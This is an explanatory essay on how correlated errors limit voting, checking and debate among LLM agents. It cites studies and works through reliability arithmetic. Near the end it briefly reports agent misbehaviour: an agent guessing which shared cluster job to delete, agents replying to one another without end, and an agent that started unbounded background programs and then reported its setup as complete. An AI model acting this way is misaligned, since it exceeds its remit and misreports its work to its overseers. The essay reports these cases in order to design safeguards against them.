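Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common except the task. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. On that one input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

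P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Under independence, there would be only the first term. The second term is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero if all inputs are equally hard and positive otherwise.

Suppose a system receives two inputs, A and B, equally often. Every program handles A correctly, but one in five fails on B, so the average program fails 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail 1% of the time. They actually both fail on 4% of B inputs, or 2% of all inputs. A majority vote of three fails 5.2% of the time, instead of the 2.8% expected under independence. The programs fail together because B is harder than A, even though no programmer copied another and their training may have been quite different.

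But an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose a second team works in a way that makes B easy but leads one programmer in five to get A wrong. Its programs also fail 10% of the time, but never on the same input as the first team's. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood used a model of redundant hardware to reach the same conclusion, that components that differ by design can, in theory, do better than independent ones.

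A weaker result holds for any two methods. For any numbers a and b, ab is at most (a² + b²)/2, so a pair with one program from each method fails together no more often than same-method pairs do on average. Such a pair can still fail together more often than two programs from the better method. For agents, the benefit of changing the model, language or prompt therefore depends on whether the change affects which inputs are hard.

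### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The agents ran on 23 models in all, and each model had to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. Most of the other attempts produced no usable program or one that crashed immediately.

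On one million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language made little difference, since the programs in each language had 419 joint failures among themselves.

One geometric mistake caused most of these. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this mistake can wrongly report that the points don't fit.

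Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle condition seems hard rather than ambiguous, because it is clear and the mistake is geometric. A rarer shared failure did involve ambiguity. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured an angle from the other side, which again is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not under the prescribed comparison function. Four students had already made mistakes with that function in 1986. A rule for deciding when two numbers count as equal is part of the system and can itself cause failures.

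The mistake with the circles appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents, but not in Codex's 11 accepted programs, none of which failed on any input. This shows that the choice of agent can change which inputs are hard, as Littlewood and Miller's argument requires. Eleven programs for one task are too few to show that Codex is generally better at geometry.

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a triple, and 68% of triples never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

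As in 1986, one bad program accounts for much of the improvement. It failed on 10,469 inputs, which is 56% of the failures across all 48 programs, and any two other programs outvote it on nearly all of those inputs. Without that program, the published counts imply an average of about 173 failures for a single program and 123 for a triple, so voting removes about 29% of the failures instead of two thirds.

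### Why many triples still fail on 419 inputs

The counts also imply that 18 of the 48 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs. A triple with none or one of these 18 gets all 419 right, because the other members outvote the mistaken one. A triple with two or three of them gets all 419 wrong. The number of triples of the second kind is

153 × 30 + 816 = 5,406

where 153 is the number of pairs among the 18, 30 is the number of other programs that can complete a triple, and 816 is the number of triples that consist entirely of the 18. That is 31% of all triples. Only 46 other triples ever fail, and they do so on about ten inputs each.

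Sixteen of the 18 programs fail only on these 419 inputs, about 0.04% of the total. The other two also fail elsewhere, and one of them is the program with 10,469 failures. If the failures of those 16 were independent, the voting formula would predict that a vote of three of them fails on about one input in two million. But the result on these inputs is effectively decided once, when the developer picks the three programs, and depends on whether most of them contain the mistake. A randomly chosen program contains it with probability 18/48, or 37.5%. With that probability, the same formula gives a 32% chance that most of the three contain the mistake, close to the actual 31%. Even with five programs, a majority would contain it 27% of the time.

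This is a concrete example of the shared cause in the beta-factor model. Adding more votes helps only slowly when a mistake is this common, whereas correcting the specification (by adding a sentence about the smallest circle, for example) might remove the mistake from every program. Ron and colleagues suggest using joint failures to find the parts of a specification that lead to such mistakes, which may be the best use of a large set of versions.

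### Twelve models and 224 problems

A result from one specification may not carry over to others. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages with three kinds of prompt, five times for each combination. The researchers had removed problems too easy or too hard to reveal differences, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

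A program counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every remaining test. Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. (These averages depend on how one weights the problems. Among all the programs that passed the basic tests, only about 68% passed the rest.)

To judge whether 0.03 is a large or a small gain, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how reliable each group would have been if its programs had failed independently at their observed rates. They then divided the actual gain by the gain that independence would have given:

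effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members)

The result was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, which means independent programs would have gained more than twice as much. The calculation treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, so the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described accounts for some of the shortfall.

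The groups differed mainly in which models wrote the programs:

| What the three programs share | Effectiveness if they share it | Effectiveness if they differ in it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Asking a model for an unconventional solution, one of the three prompts, therefore did little to make its failures different. Switching to another model did more. The best pair by this measure was GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with an effectiveness of 0.59 for three programs and 0.69 for five. With two weak models, adding more programs could even make the results worse.

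The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. This mistake made different programs fail different tests, so a vote could correct some of the failures. A table of failures would have made the programs look more diverse than they were, and a slightly different set of tests might have made them fail together.

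No combination of models in the study was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98, while the strongest pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. The study didn't include the largest models of its time, so these scores are out of date, but in any generation, combining a strong model's votes with those of weaker models can give less reliable answers than using the strong model alone.

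### An average program or the best one

Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful, while Nogueira and colleagues conclude that current models fall short of what it needs. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Ron and colleagues compare the average triple of programs with the average single program. Nogueira and colleagues also find an improvement on that comparison, but they find that voting does badly compared with the best single model and with the result expected if errors were independent.

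Voting also does badly by those standards in Ron and colleagues' data. More than half of their single programs never failed, so no group of three could do better. A developer who had used only Codex would have had no observed failures with or without a vote.

Which comparison matters depends on whether the developer can identify the best program beforehand. The 200 acceptance tests were too few to do this. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests 92% of the time, and detecting the fault with 95% probability takes about 7,000 tests with known answers. A developer who has that many tests should use them to choose a program, and can probably repair the fault as well. If the developer doesn't have them, a vote gives some protection against an unlucky choice.

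Agents write the programs once, and running three small programs on every input is usually cheap. But if the agents themselves vote on each input, as the three safety agents in the chemical pipeline do, the developer pays for the tokens used in every vote. Nogueira and colleagues' advice to measure the strongest single model first applies even more in that case.

### Stopping when the answers differ

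When answers differ, a system can shut down or switch to a safe state instead of outputting the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson describe two systems of their time that ran two programs and compared their outputs. In the Airbus A310, a lasting difference between the programs that controlled the slats and flaps disconnected the system, and the crew used backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, a difference turned the signals red.

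Requiring all three programs to agree before the system answers would also have helped with the mistake about circles. The system could then give a wrong answer on the 419 inputs only if all three programs contained the mistake, which is true of 816 triples, or 4.7%. Under a majority vote, 31% of triples gave wrong answers on those inputs. With the stricter rule, triples in which only one or two programs contain the mistake would give no answer there.

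This works only if the system can safely stop or pass the input to somebody else. It also requires a way to recognise equivalent answers, or the system will stop too often. For H-codes a program can compare two sets exactly. For free text it needs a looser rule, which may then treat two different answers as the same. (Agents can also discuss their answers before they vote, but then their votes are no longer separate.)

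### Voting on small steps

In a long task, voting after every step can work much better than voting only on the finished answer. Under the series model, an agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time completes the whole task about 37% of the time. If three such agents each do the whole task, a majority of them is right only about 30% of the time. If they do the same amount of work but vote after every step and all continue from the winning result, each step fails about 0.03% of the time and the whole task succeeds about 97% of the time. These figures assume that the agents' errors are independent.

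*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea on an extreme scale with MAKER, a system that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER gives each move to a new agent, which sees only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The agent returns the next move and the resulting position.

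The number of votes isn't fixed. MAKER keeps asking for votes until one answer leads every other by k. Suppose only two answers compete, and each vote is right with probability p. If the right answer wins, it has received k more votes than the wrong one. Now swap right and wrong in that sequence of votes. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The same factor applies to every such sequence, so the step is right with probability

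P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and all s steps are right with probability Pˢ, if errors on different steps are independent. For 1,048,575 steps at p = 0.99, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that one step is wrong | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

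Raising the required lead k from 3 to 4 adds only about one vote per step, because at this accuracy nearly all the votes are right and the winner usually takes an immediate lead. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a separate reasoning mode, which got roughly one step in a thousand wrong. They set k to 3, and MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

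The result is limited to carrying out a known plan, which is what Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test. The prompt contained the strategy, so the agents never had to work out how to solve the puzzle, and a few lines of ordinary code can solve it too. Many real tasks don't come with a list of small steps that each have one right answer. In a first attempt to have agents divide the task themselves, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers about 95% of the time.

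### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

If p is below 0.5, raising k makes the vote less likely to pick the right answer. Suppose a model gets a certain step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. The vote then picks the right answer 23% of the time with k = 3, 16% with k = 4, and under 2% with k = 10. If every step in a task must be right, one such step is enough to ruin the whole.

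An average error rate doesn't reveal such steps. A model that is always right on 98% of steps and right half the time on the other 2% has an average accuracy of 0.99, the same as in the table. But a million-step task would contain about 20,000 steps that the model gets right only half the time, and no value of k could make it likely to complete the task correctly. This is Eckhardt and Lee's argument applied to steps instead of inputs.

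If the wrong votes split among several answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as it is more likely than any single wrong answer. Something like this may have helped MAKER on move 10,241, which took 18 votes, far more than any other move. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some agents read one peg from the wrong end and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. In two of the published responses, the agents chose the same wrong move but wrote down the resulting position differently. Because MAKER compares the move and the position together, it counted these as two different answers instead of adding their votes together.

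The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Responses that long were usually confused, and about 10% of them were wrong. Discarding these responses hardly changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the cases in which two agents failed on the same move.

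Before a long run, a designer can look for steps that agents tend to get wrong by collecting several votes on a sample of steps with known answers. Such a step needs a clearer prompt, a different model or division into smaller steps. But a sample can miss rare cases. In an early trial, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times, yet the full run contained one of these rare cases, move 10,241.

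### The independence assumption in the Six Sigma Agent

The most ambitious claim for voting comes from Lyzr, a company that sells software for building agents. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a system that divides a business task into small actions and has five agents perform each one. If the agents disagree too much, the system adds more, up to 13. Patel and colleagues state that agents with a 5% error rate together reach 3.4 errors per million actions, the standard of Six Sigma, a quality-control method from manufacturing.

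The figure of 3.4 errors per million actions appears to be calculated rather than measured. The paper's appendix derives it from the formula for a majority vote among independent agents, but for 13 agents with a 5% error rate, that formula gives about 1.0 per million. Confirming a rate of 3.4 per million by testing would take almost 900,000 actions in a row without an error, and the paper doesn't report how many actions the researchers tested.

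Patel and colleagues' own results also cast doubt on the assumption that agents fail independently. If five agents each fail independently 5% of the time, two or more of them fail on 2.3% of actions. Votes should therefore be contested no more often than that, but the paper reports contested votes on about 11% of actions. Some actions may be much harder than others, or the agents may fail more than 5% of the time, and either would undermine the calculation.

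The paper even gives a formula for dependent errors. If agents fail together in a share ρ of cases and independently in the rest, the vote's error rate is at most

(1 − ρ) × (error rate under independence) + ρ × p

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between agents on different model families, which is low compared with other studies. With p = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. A beta-binomial model, in which difficulty varies gradually from one action to the next, gives a lower rate at the same correlation, but it is still about 1,900 per million.

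The paper nevertheless concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99. That number comes from an algebraic error: the paper's expression gives 1 − ρ instead of ρ. Solved correctly for 13 agents, the formula allows a correlation of only about 0.00005.

The rule for adding agents can also let errors through. The published algorithm accepts an answer once 60% of the agents agree on it, so three out of five are enough. If those three make the same mistake, the system never consults the other eight agents. Under the paper's worst-case formula for five agents, this could let through about 1,160 errors per million, even if the agents' errors are fully independent.

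A correlation as small as 0.00005 is also practically impossible to demonstrate. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, argues that for conventional software at very high levels of reliability, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Having five agents vote may well cut a 5% error rate to 1% or less, and a designer can check that with a few thousand test cases. To claim only a few errors per million, the designer would need something other than a vote, such as a program that can verify each answer.

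## Having agents check one another's work

Checking requires only one complete answer to a question, while voting requires several. The checker can be the agent that did the work, a separate agent, a group of agents that debate the answer, or an ordinary program such as a compiler. These options differ mainly in how likely the checker is to miss the errors that the worker tends to make.

### The arithmetic of a checker

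Suppose a worker gets 10% of items wrong, and a checker catches 80% of the errors but also rejects 10% of the correct work. Out of 1,000 items, 100 are wrong, and 20 of those get past the checker. It also accepts 810 of the 900 correct items. About 2.4% of accepted items (20 of 830) are therefore wrong. In general, if the worker's error rate is e, the checker catches a share d of errors and it wrongly rejects a share f of correct work, the share of accepted items that are wrong is

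w = e(1 − d) / (e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f))

The checker improves on the worker's error rate only if it rejects a larger share of the wrong items than of the correct ones. A checker that rejects half of all items at random leaves the error rate at 10%. Wrong rejections matter even when the checker catches most errors. In the example, 90 of the 170 rejected items were correct, so a person who reviews the rejected items will find that most are fine and may start approving them without checking carefully.

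Now suppose that half of the errors lie in a blind spot the worker and the checker share, such as misreading the same footnote symbol. If the checker catches only 20% of these errors and still catches 80% of the others, it misses 40 + 10 = 50 errors, and about 5.8% of accepted items (50 of 860) are wrong. A designer who tested the checker on artificial errors outside the blind spot would have expected 2.4%. Designers should therefore measure the catch rate on errors the worker really made.

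Many systems send rejected work back to the worker for another attempt. The effect depends on whether the worker makes the same mistake again. The table shows the share of accepted items that are wrong, assuming that the checker judges each attempt afresh:

| What the worker does on a retry | One attempt | Up to three attempts | Until accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts afresh, with no shared blind spot | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
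| Repeats its mistakes in the blind spot, starts afresh elsewhere | 5.8% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Repeats every mistake, with no shared blind spot | 2.4% | 5.1% | 10% |

When the worker starts afresh on each retry, more items get an accepted answer, and the accepted answers are no worse. When the worker repeats a mistake, each retry gives the checker another chance to miss it. A checker with an 80% chance of catching an error on each attempt will accept it within three attempts 49% of the time, and will eventually accept it if retries are unlimited. Retries do little further harm with errors in the checker's blind spot, because most of those get through on the first attempt, but they don't fix them either. A simple precaution is to compare each new answer with the rejected one. If they are the same, the program should send the item to a person or a different kind of check.

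### Self-review

The simplest check is to ask an agent to review its own answer. Agents that operate browsers and desktop programs repaired just over half of their own errors, as an earlier section described, but they could see on the screen what their actions had done. An agent that only rereads its own reasoning has no new evidence. It may catch a slip, such as a miscopied number, but it has no obvious way to catch a false belief. Althoubi's tests with Qwen3 are consistent with this, since two wrong answers from the same reasoning model matched 74% of the time.

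Self-review also usually lets the agent rewrite its answer, which is riskier than letting it only reject one. Suppose the checker from the example, without the blind spot, repairs every error it catches but spoils every correct item it objects to. It repairs 80 items and spoils 90, leaving 110 of the 1,000 wrong, compared with 100 before the review. Reviewers that are equally good at spotting errors can therefore make the work better or worse depending on whether they are allowed to edit it.

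Still, adding more copies of the same model can be worse than letting one copy review itself. Bertalanič and Fortuna, in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared agents that corrected themselves in isolation with copies of one model that debated without guidance. The self-correcting agents did better, and on hard benchmarks the debating copies often did worse than a single isolated model.

### A separate reviewer

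A reviewer with its own context can avoid errors that come from the worker's context, such as a wrong assumption made hours earlier. This is probably part of why Cognition's reviewing agent worked best when it shared no context with the agent that wrote the code. But a fresh context doesn't remove errors that come from the model itself, and even different models share many of these.

Kim, Garg and colleagues examined how shared errors affect grading. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for other models. Each judge overrated weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Some judges especially inflated the scores of models from their own company. Judges underrated stronger models, because they marked a right answer as wrong whenever their own answer was wrong.

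These two mistakes can cancel out in the total and hide how often the judge is wrong. Agents A and B from the section on shared errors each classified 100 substances and got 70 right, and they gave the same class for 69. If A judges B against its own answers, B scores 69%, almost exactly its true score of 70%. But A has accepted 12 of B's wrong answers and rejected 13 of its right ones, so 25 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. This judge might be good enough for comparing models, but not for filtering B's work.

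In a larger test, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions, without access to the answer key. They measured similarity separately, from the same models' multiple-choice answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Much of this reflects accuracy, since better models are also more similar to a good judge, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Earlier researchers had found that models favour their own output, and these results show that the usual remedy of picking a different model as the judge isn't enough.

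In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A judge doesn't need to recognise or prefer its relatives for this to happen. It only needs to believe the same false things. Hiding the author's name or removing stylistic clues would therefore not cure the bias. (All the models in this test are old by now, and the effect tended to be weaker for larger judges.)

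Another common idea is to chain two judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on work that people had rated. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they reasoned more. Passing items from one kind of judge to the other gained little. Some of these "errors" may reflect conventions that the human raters never wrote down, and a clearer rubric could fix those more cheaply than a second judge.

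In the example, a second model with the same blind spot, checking the items the first one accepted, lowers the share of wrong items only from 5.8% to about 4.5% and rejects another 10% of the correct work. The real improvement is probably smaller, because this calculation assumes that the two checkers' verdicts are otherwise independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend using items with known answers to measure each judge's errors separately for each model it judges.

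### Work that has no answer key

Nobody can look up whether a research plan or a design is sound. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experts prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

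The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. Every other model was within the margin of error of guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general agent tasks. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the models' ranking means little, but none came close to the experts. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

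A checker this weak rejects a lot of work for a small improvement in accuracy. If it caught 60% of errors and wrongly rejected 40% of correct work, it would reject 42% of all items in the example and lower the share of wrong items from 10% to 6.9% among those it accepted.

Some of the models' mistakes came from how the researchers presented the proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure comes from the same setup as the overall 60%, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Removing the question from the input improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by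 17 points. Anyone who uses a model as a judge can guard against both problems by running each comparison in both orders and leaving out information that the judge shouldn't weigh.

A judgment can match an expert's and still be wrong, and the experts in *TASTE* barely agreed with one another. Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time. After discussion, the rate was 49% across all judgments and 68% among only the strongly confident ones. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, while the model used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More effort on both sides might change the result.

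*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests a related judgment on 1,099 real proposals for machine-learning research. Ho, Liu and colleagues asked 12 leading models whether each proposal's method was sound, and compared the answers with labels derived from human reviews. The models were persistently too optimistic. In the formula, an optimistic checker has a low f, which makes it pleasant to work with, but also a low d.

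### Debate

In a debate, each agent answers a question, reads the other agents' answers and arguments, and may revise its own answer over several rounds. A program then usually picks the majority answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) popularised the method with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, which reported that several copies of a model made fewer arithmetic and factual mistakes after debating.

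When agents debate and then vote, the vote alone could explain any gain in accuracy. *Debate or Vote* (2025) tested this by also taking a vote on the answers the agents gave before any discussion. Across seven benchmarks, that vote accounted for most of the improvement that people had credited to debate.

The paper also offers a mathematical explanation. Let pₜ be an agent's belief in the right answer after t rounds. If the agent treats its peers' answers as evidence but has no special ability to tell which are right, then

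E[pₜ₊₁ | pₜ] = pₜ

Such a process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current one. Individual agents may become more or less accurate, but on average the discussion doesn't move them towards the truth.

In a simpler model, five agents choose between two answers, and each is independently right with probability 0.6. They meet in random pairs, and whenever two disagree, one adopts the other's answer, until all five agree. If each side is equally likely to give way, the chance of ending on the right answer equals the share of agents who started with it. When three of the five start with the right answer, a majority vote would always choose it, but the debate ends on it only 60% of the time. Averaged over all starting positions, the debate is also right 60% of the time, no better than a single agent, while a majority vote on the first answers would be right 68% of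 the time.

The result changes if right answers are more persuasive. When the agent with the right answer wins 60% of disagreements, the group is right 77% of the time, which is better than the vote. When the agent with the wrong answer wins 60%, the group is right only 41% of the time. So a designer considering a debate should find out whether right or wrong answers tend to win on their own task.

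### Agents that follow the majority

Agents often defer to the majority rather than to arguments. In an experiment described in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz and colleagues showed one agent at a time the choices of all the others and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree. Most models still tended to adopt the more popular option, so a small early lead could grow until the whole group agreed. More capable models could keep groups of 1,000 or more in agreement.

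The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues copied a 2006 study in which visitors to a website downloaded songs, so its agents can be compared with people. When agents could see a count of earlier recommendations, their choices moved about nine times as far from independent judgment as people's did, and about four times as far when the list was also sorted by count. The comparison is rough because the songs and the task were different. Choices by models without a reasoning mode moved two to three times as far as those by reasoning models, although GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, did not fit the pattern.

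An agent may adopt its peers' answer even when its own calculations support a different one. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested this with questions that require an intermediate fact. To name the capital of the country where somebody was born, for example, a model must first identify the country. Scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, and the researchers examined the model's internal activity while it replied. Agents that adopted the wrong answer still represented the intermediate fact behind their original one. Unanimity after a debate can therefore overstate how far the agents' own calculations support the result.

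In the same experiment, Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, gave in to its peers on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. The effect may be weaker or even reversed in other models, but as a simple precaution, a system that shortens an agent's context during a debate should probably keep the agent's first answer.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily help against a wrong majority. In 36 experiments with 12,804 traces, Shehata and Li (2026) found that in groups made up mostly of related models, adding agents made wrong answers more stable rather than right ones more likely. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2026) offer a possible reason in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*. An agent that receives 100 messages may base its answer on only a few. In their simplified mathematical model, if every agent's attention is this narrow, the group has only as much information as a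 small, fixed number of independent agents, however large it gets. Wide attention fixes this only if influence runs both ways and every agent is connected to the same number of others. A group with an orchestrator that every agent listens to doesn't meet the second condition.

### Where discussion helps

*Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026), which covers more than 10,000 groups of agents, reports the clearest favourable result. On mathematics questions, exchanging messages made the groups more accurate, and agents with the right answer influenced the others most. This is the case in which agents resolve more than half of their disagreements in favour of the right answer. It makes sense for mathematics, where an agent that can't find a solution may still be able to follow one. When the same kind of groups discussed political statements, which had no right answer, their opinions often drifted to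 the political right.

Zou's result and that of Bertalanič and Fortuna seem to conflict, but they may differ because of whether many agents share a misconception. If many copies of a model hold the same misconception about a hard question, the lone agent with the right answer faces a majority with a convincing argument. *Debate or Vote* also found that debate can improve if the designer changes how agents revise their answers to make corrections more likely than new mistakes.

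Discussion can also help when agents know different things. In the hidden-profile tasks described earlier, groups did far better when the agents had to list their facts before voting. The experts in *TASTE* sometimes disagreed because one had misread a proposal, and a short conversation can settle such disagreements too.

The best rule for ending a debate seems to depend on the task. In *Voting or Consensus* (2025), consensus rules did 2.8% better on knowledge questions, while voting rules did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks. The paper recommends that every agent draft an answer before seeing any others, and that communication between agents be limited afterwards. Using a mix of different agents may also help. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* found that debate can turn a small bias in individual models into a strong bias in the group, including when the group acts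 as a judge, and that variety among the agents reduces this effect.

A designer can get most of the benefit of debate at little risk by saving the agents' first answers. If the answers all agree, debate adds little, since the agents are either right or share the same mistake. If they differ, the agents can exchange evidence and vote again. Comparing the votes before and after discussion with the known answers on a few hundred test items shows whether discussion improves accuracy enough to justify the extra tokens.

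### External tests

A compiler rejects a program because it breaks the rules of the programming language, and a database query returns what somebody entered in the database. Neither result depends on what a language model learned in training, so an argument that persuades every agent in a debate can't change either one. External tests are sometimes wrong too, but for other reasons, such as an untested case, an outdated record or a wrong expected value. Their errors are therefore less likely to coincide with the worker agent's.

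In the worked example, this difference matters more than how strict the check is overall. Suppose the first model checker is followed by an external test that catches 80% of errors, both inside and outside the blind spot, and wrongly rejects 10% of correct work. The share of wrong items then falls from 5.8% to about 1.4%. A second model checker with the same blind spot would reduce it only to 4.5%.

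A test is external only if its expected results come from someone other than the agent being tested, or from a source that agent didn't write. If an agent makes the mistake about circles from the N-version experiment and then writes its own tests, it will probably make the same mistake when it calculates the expected answers. Running the tests would then not expose the mistake, because the program's output would match the wrong answers.

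External tests also differ in how much they cover. A program that compiles may still do the wrong thing on every input. A test suite covers only the inputs in it, so it can easily miss a rare fault. A proof checker can cover infinitely many cases, but only for a claim that somebody has stated exactly.

A model refereeing a mathematical proof might accept the same faulty step as the model that wrote it. If the proof is written in the language Lean, a program can check every step instead. The program only tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so it can check even a proof that is too long for anybody to read.

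### Whether the test asks for the right thing

Lean can check that a proof proves the statement written in the file, but not that the statement is the one somebody meant to prove. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is that every point where the zeta function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Suppose somebody mistakenly wrote a statement that covered only zeros with a real part greater than 1. The function has no such zeros, so the statement would be true but empty, and Lean would correctly accept a short proof of it.

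Mathematicians therefore still have to check the statement, but that is far easier than refereeing a long proof. The statement and the definitions it depends on are short, and many mathematicians know what they should be. Few tasks outside mathematics have such a short and widely understood specification.

The chemical pipeline is a more typical case. A program can compare the reported H-codes with the agency's database and reject any list that doesn't match exactly. But if the research agent has picked the page for a salt of nicotine and passes on that page's identifier, the program will look up the salt, find the same codes and accept the list, even though it describes the wrong substance. To catch this error, the program must start from the identifier that the user submitted, not one that an agent passed along.

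## Limiting what agents can change through their tools

A wrong list of hazard codes does no harm until somebody acts on it. If the chemical pipeline only returns the list, a user or a checking program can still reject it, but if an agent can send it straight to a label printer, the error can end up on thousands of bottles before anyone has seen it. A check therefore prevents harm only if it comes before the action. Designers also need to limit what agents can change and make sure that somebody can reverse the changes.

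The first error is often a small guess about what a user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of its own agents' mistakes. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to somebody else. If the agent had only been asked which job was the user's, a wrong guess would have wasted a few seconds.

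### How several agents do harm together

Suppose agent A renames a function in a shared program. Agent B, which read the old version a minute earlier, then adds a file that calls the function by its old name. Each edit is correct for the version its author read, but the program no longer runs. *Position* (2026), a paper on conflicts between agents that work at the same time, calls this a stale read and argues that agents are especially prone to it because they take so long between reading and writing. If other agents change a file at random at an average rate λ, the chance that it changes during a gap of length T is

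1 − e^(−λT)

If a file changes every ten minutes on average, an ordinary program that reads it and writes to it within a hundredth of a second has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of working from an old version. The chance rises to 18% for an agent that takes two minutes between reading and writing.

Agents can also repeat an action that should happen once. An orchestrator that gets no reply from a worker may assign the same payment to another, and if the first worker was only slow, the supplier gets paid twice. Agents can also trigger one another's actions. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents kept replying to one another until their owner panicked and shut one down. Another agent responded to a monitoring request by starting two background programs with no end condition, then reported that the setup was complete.

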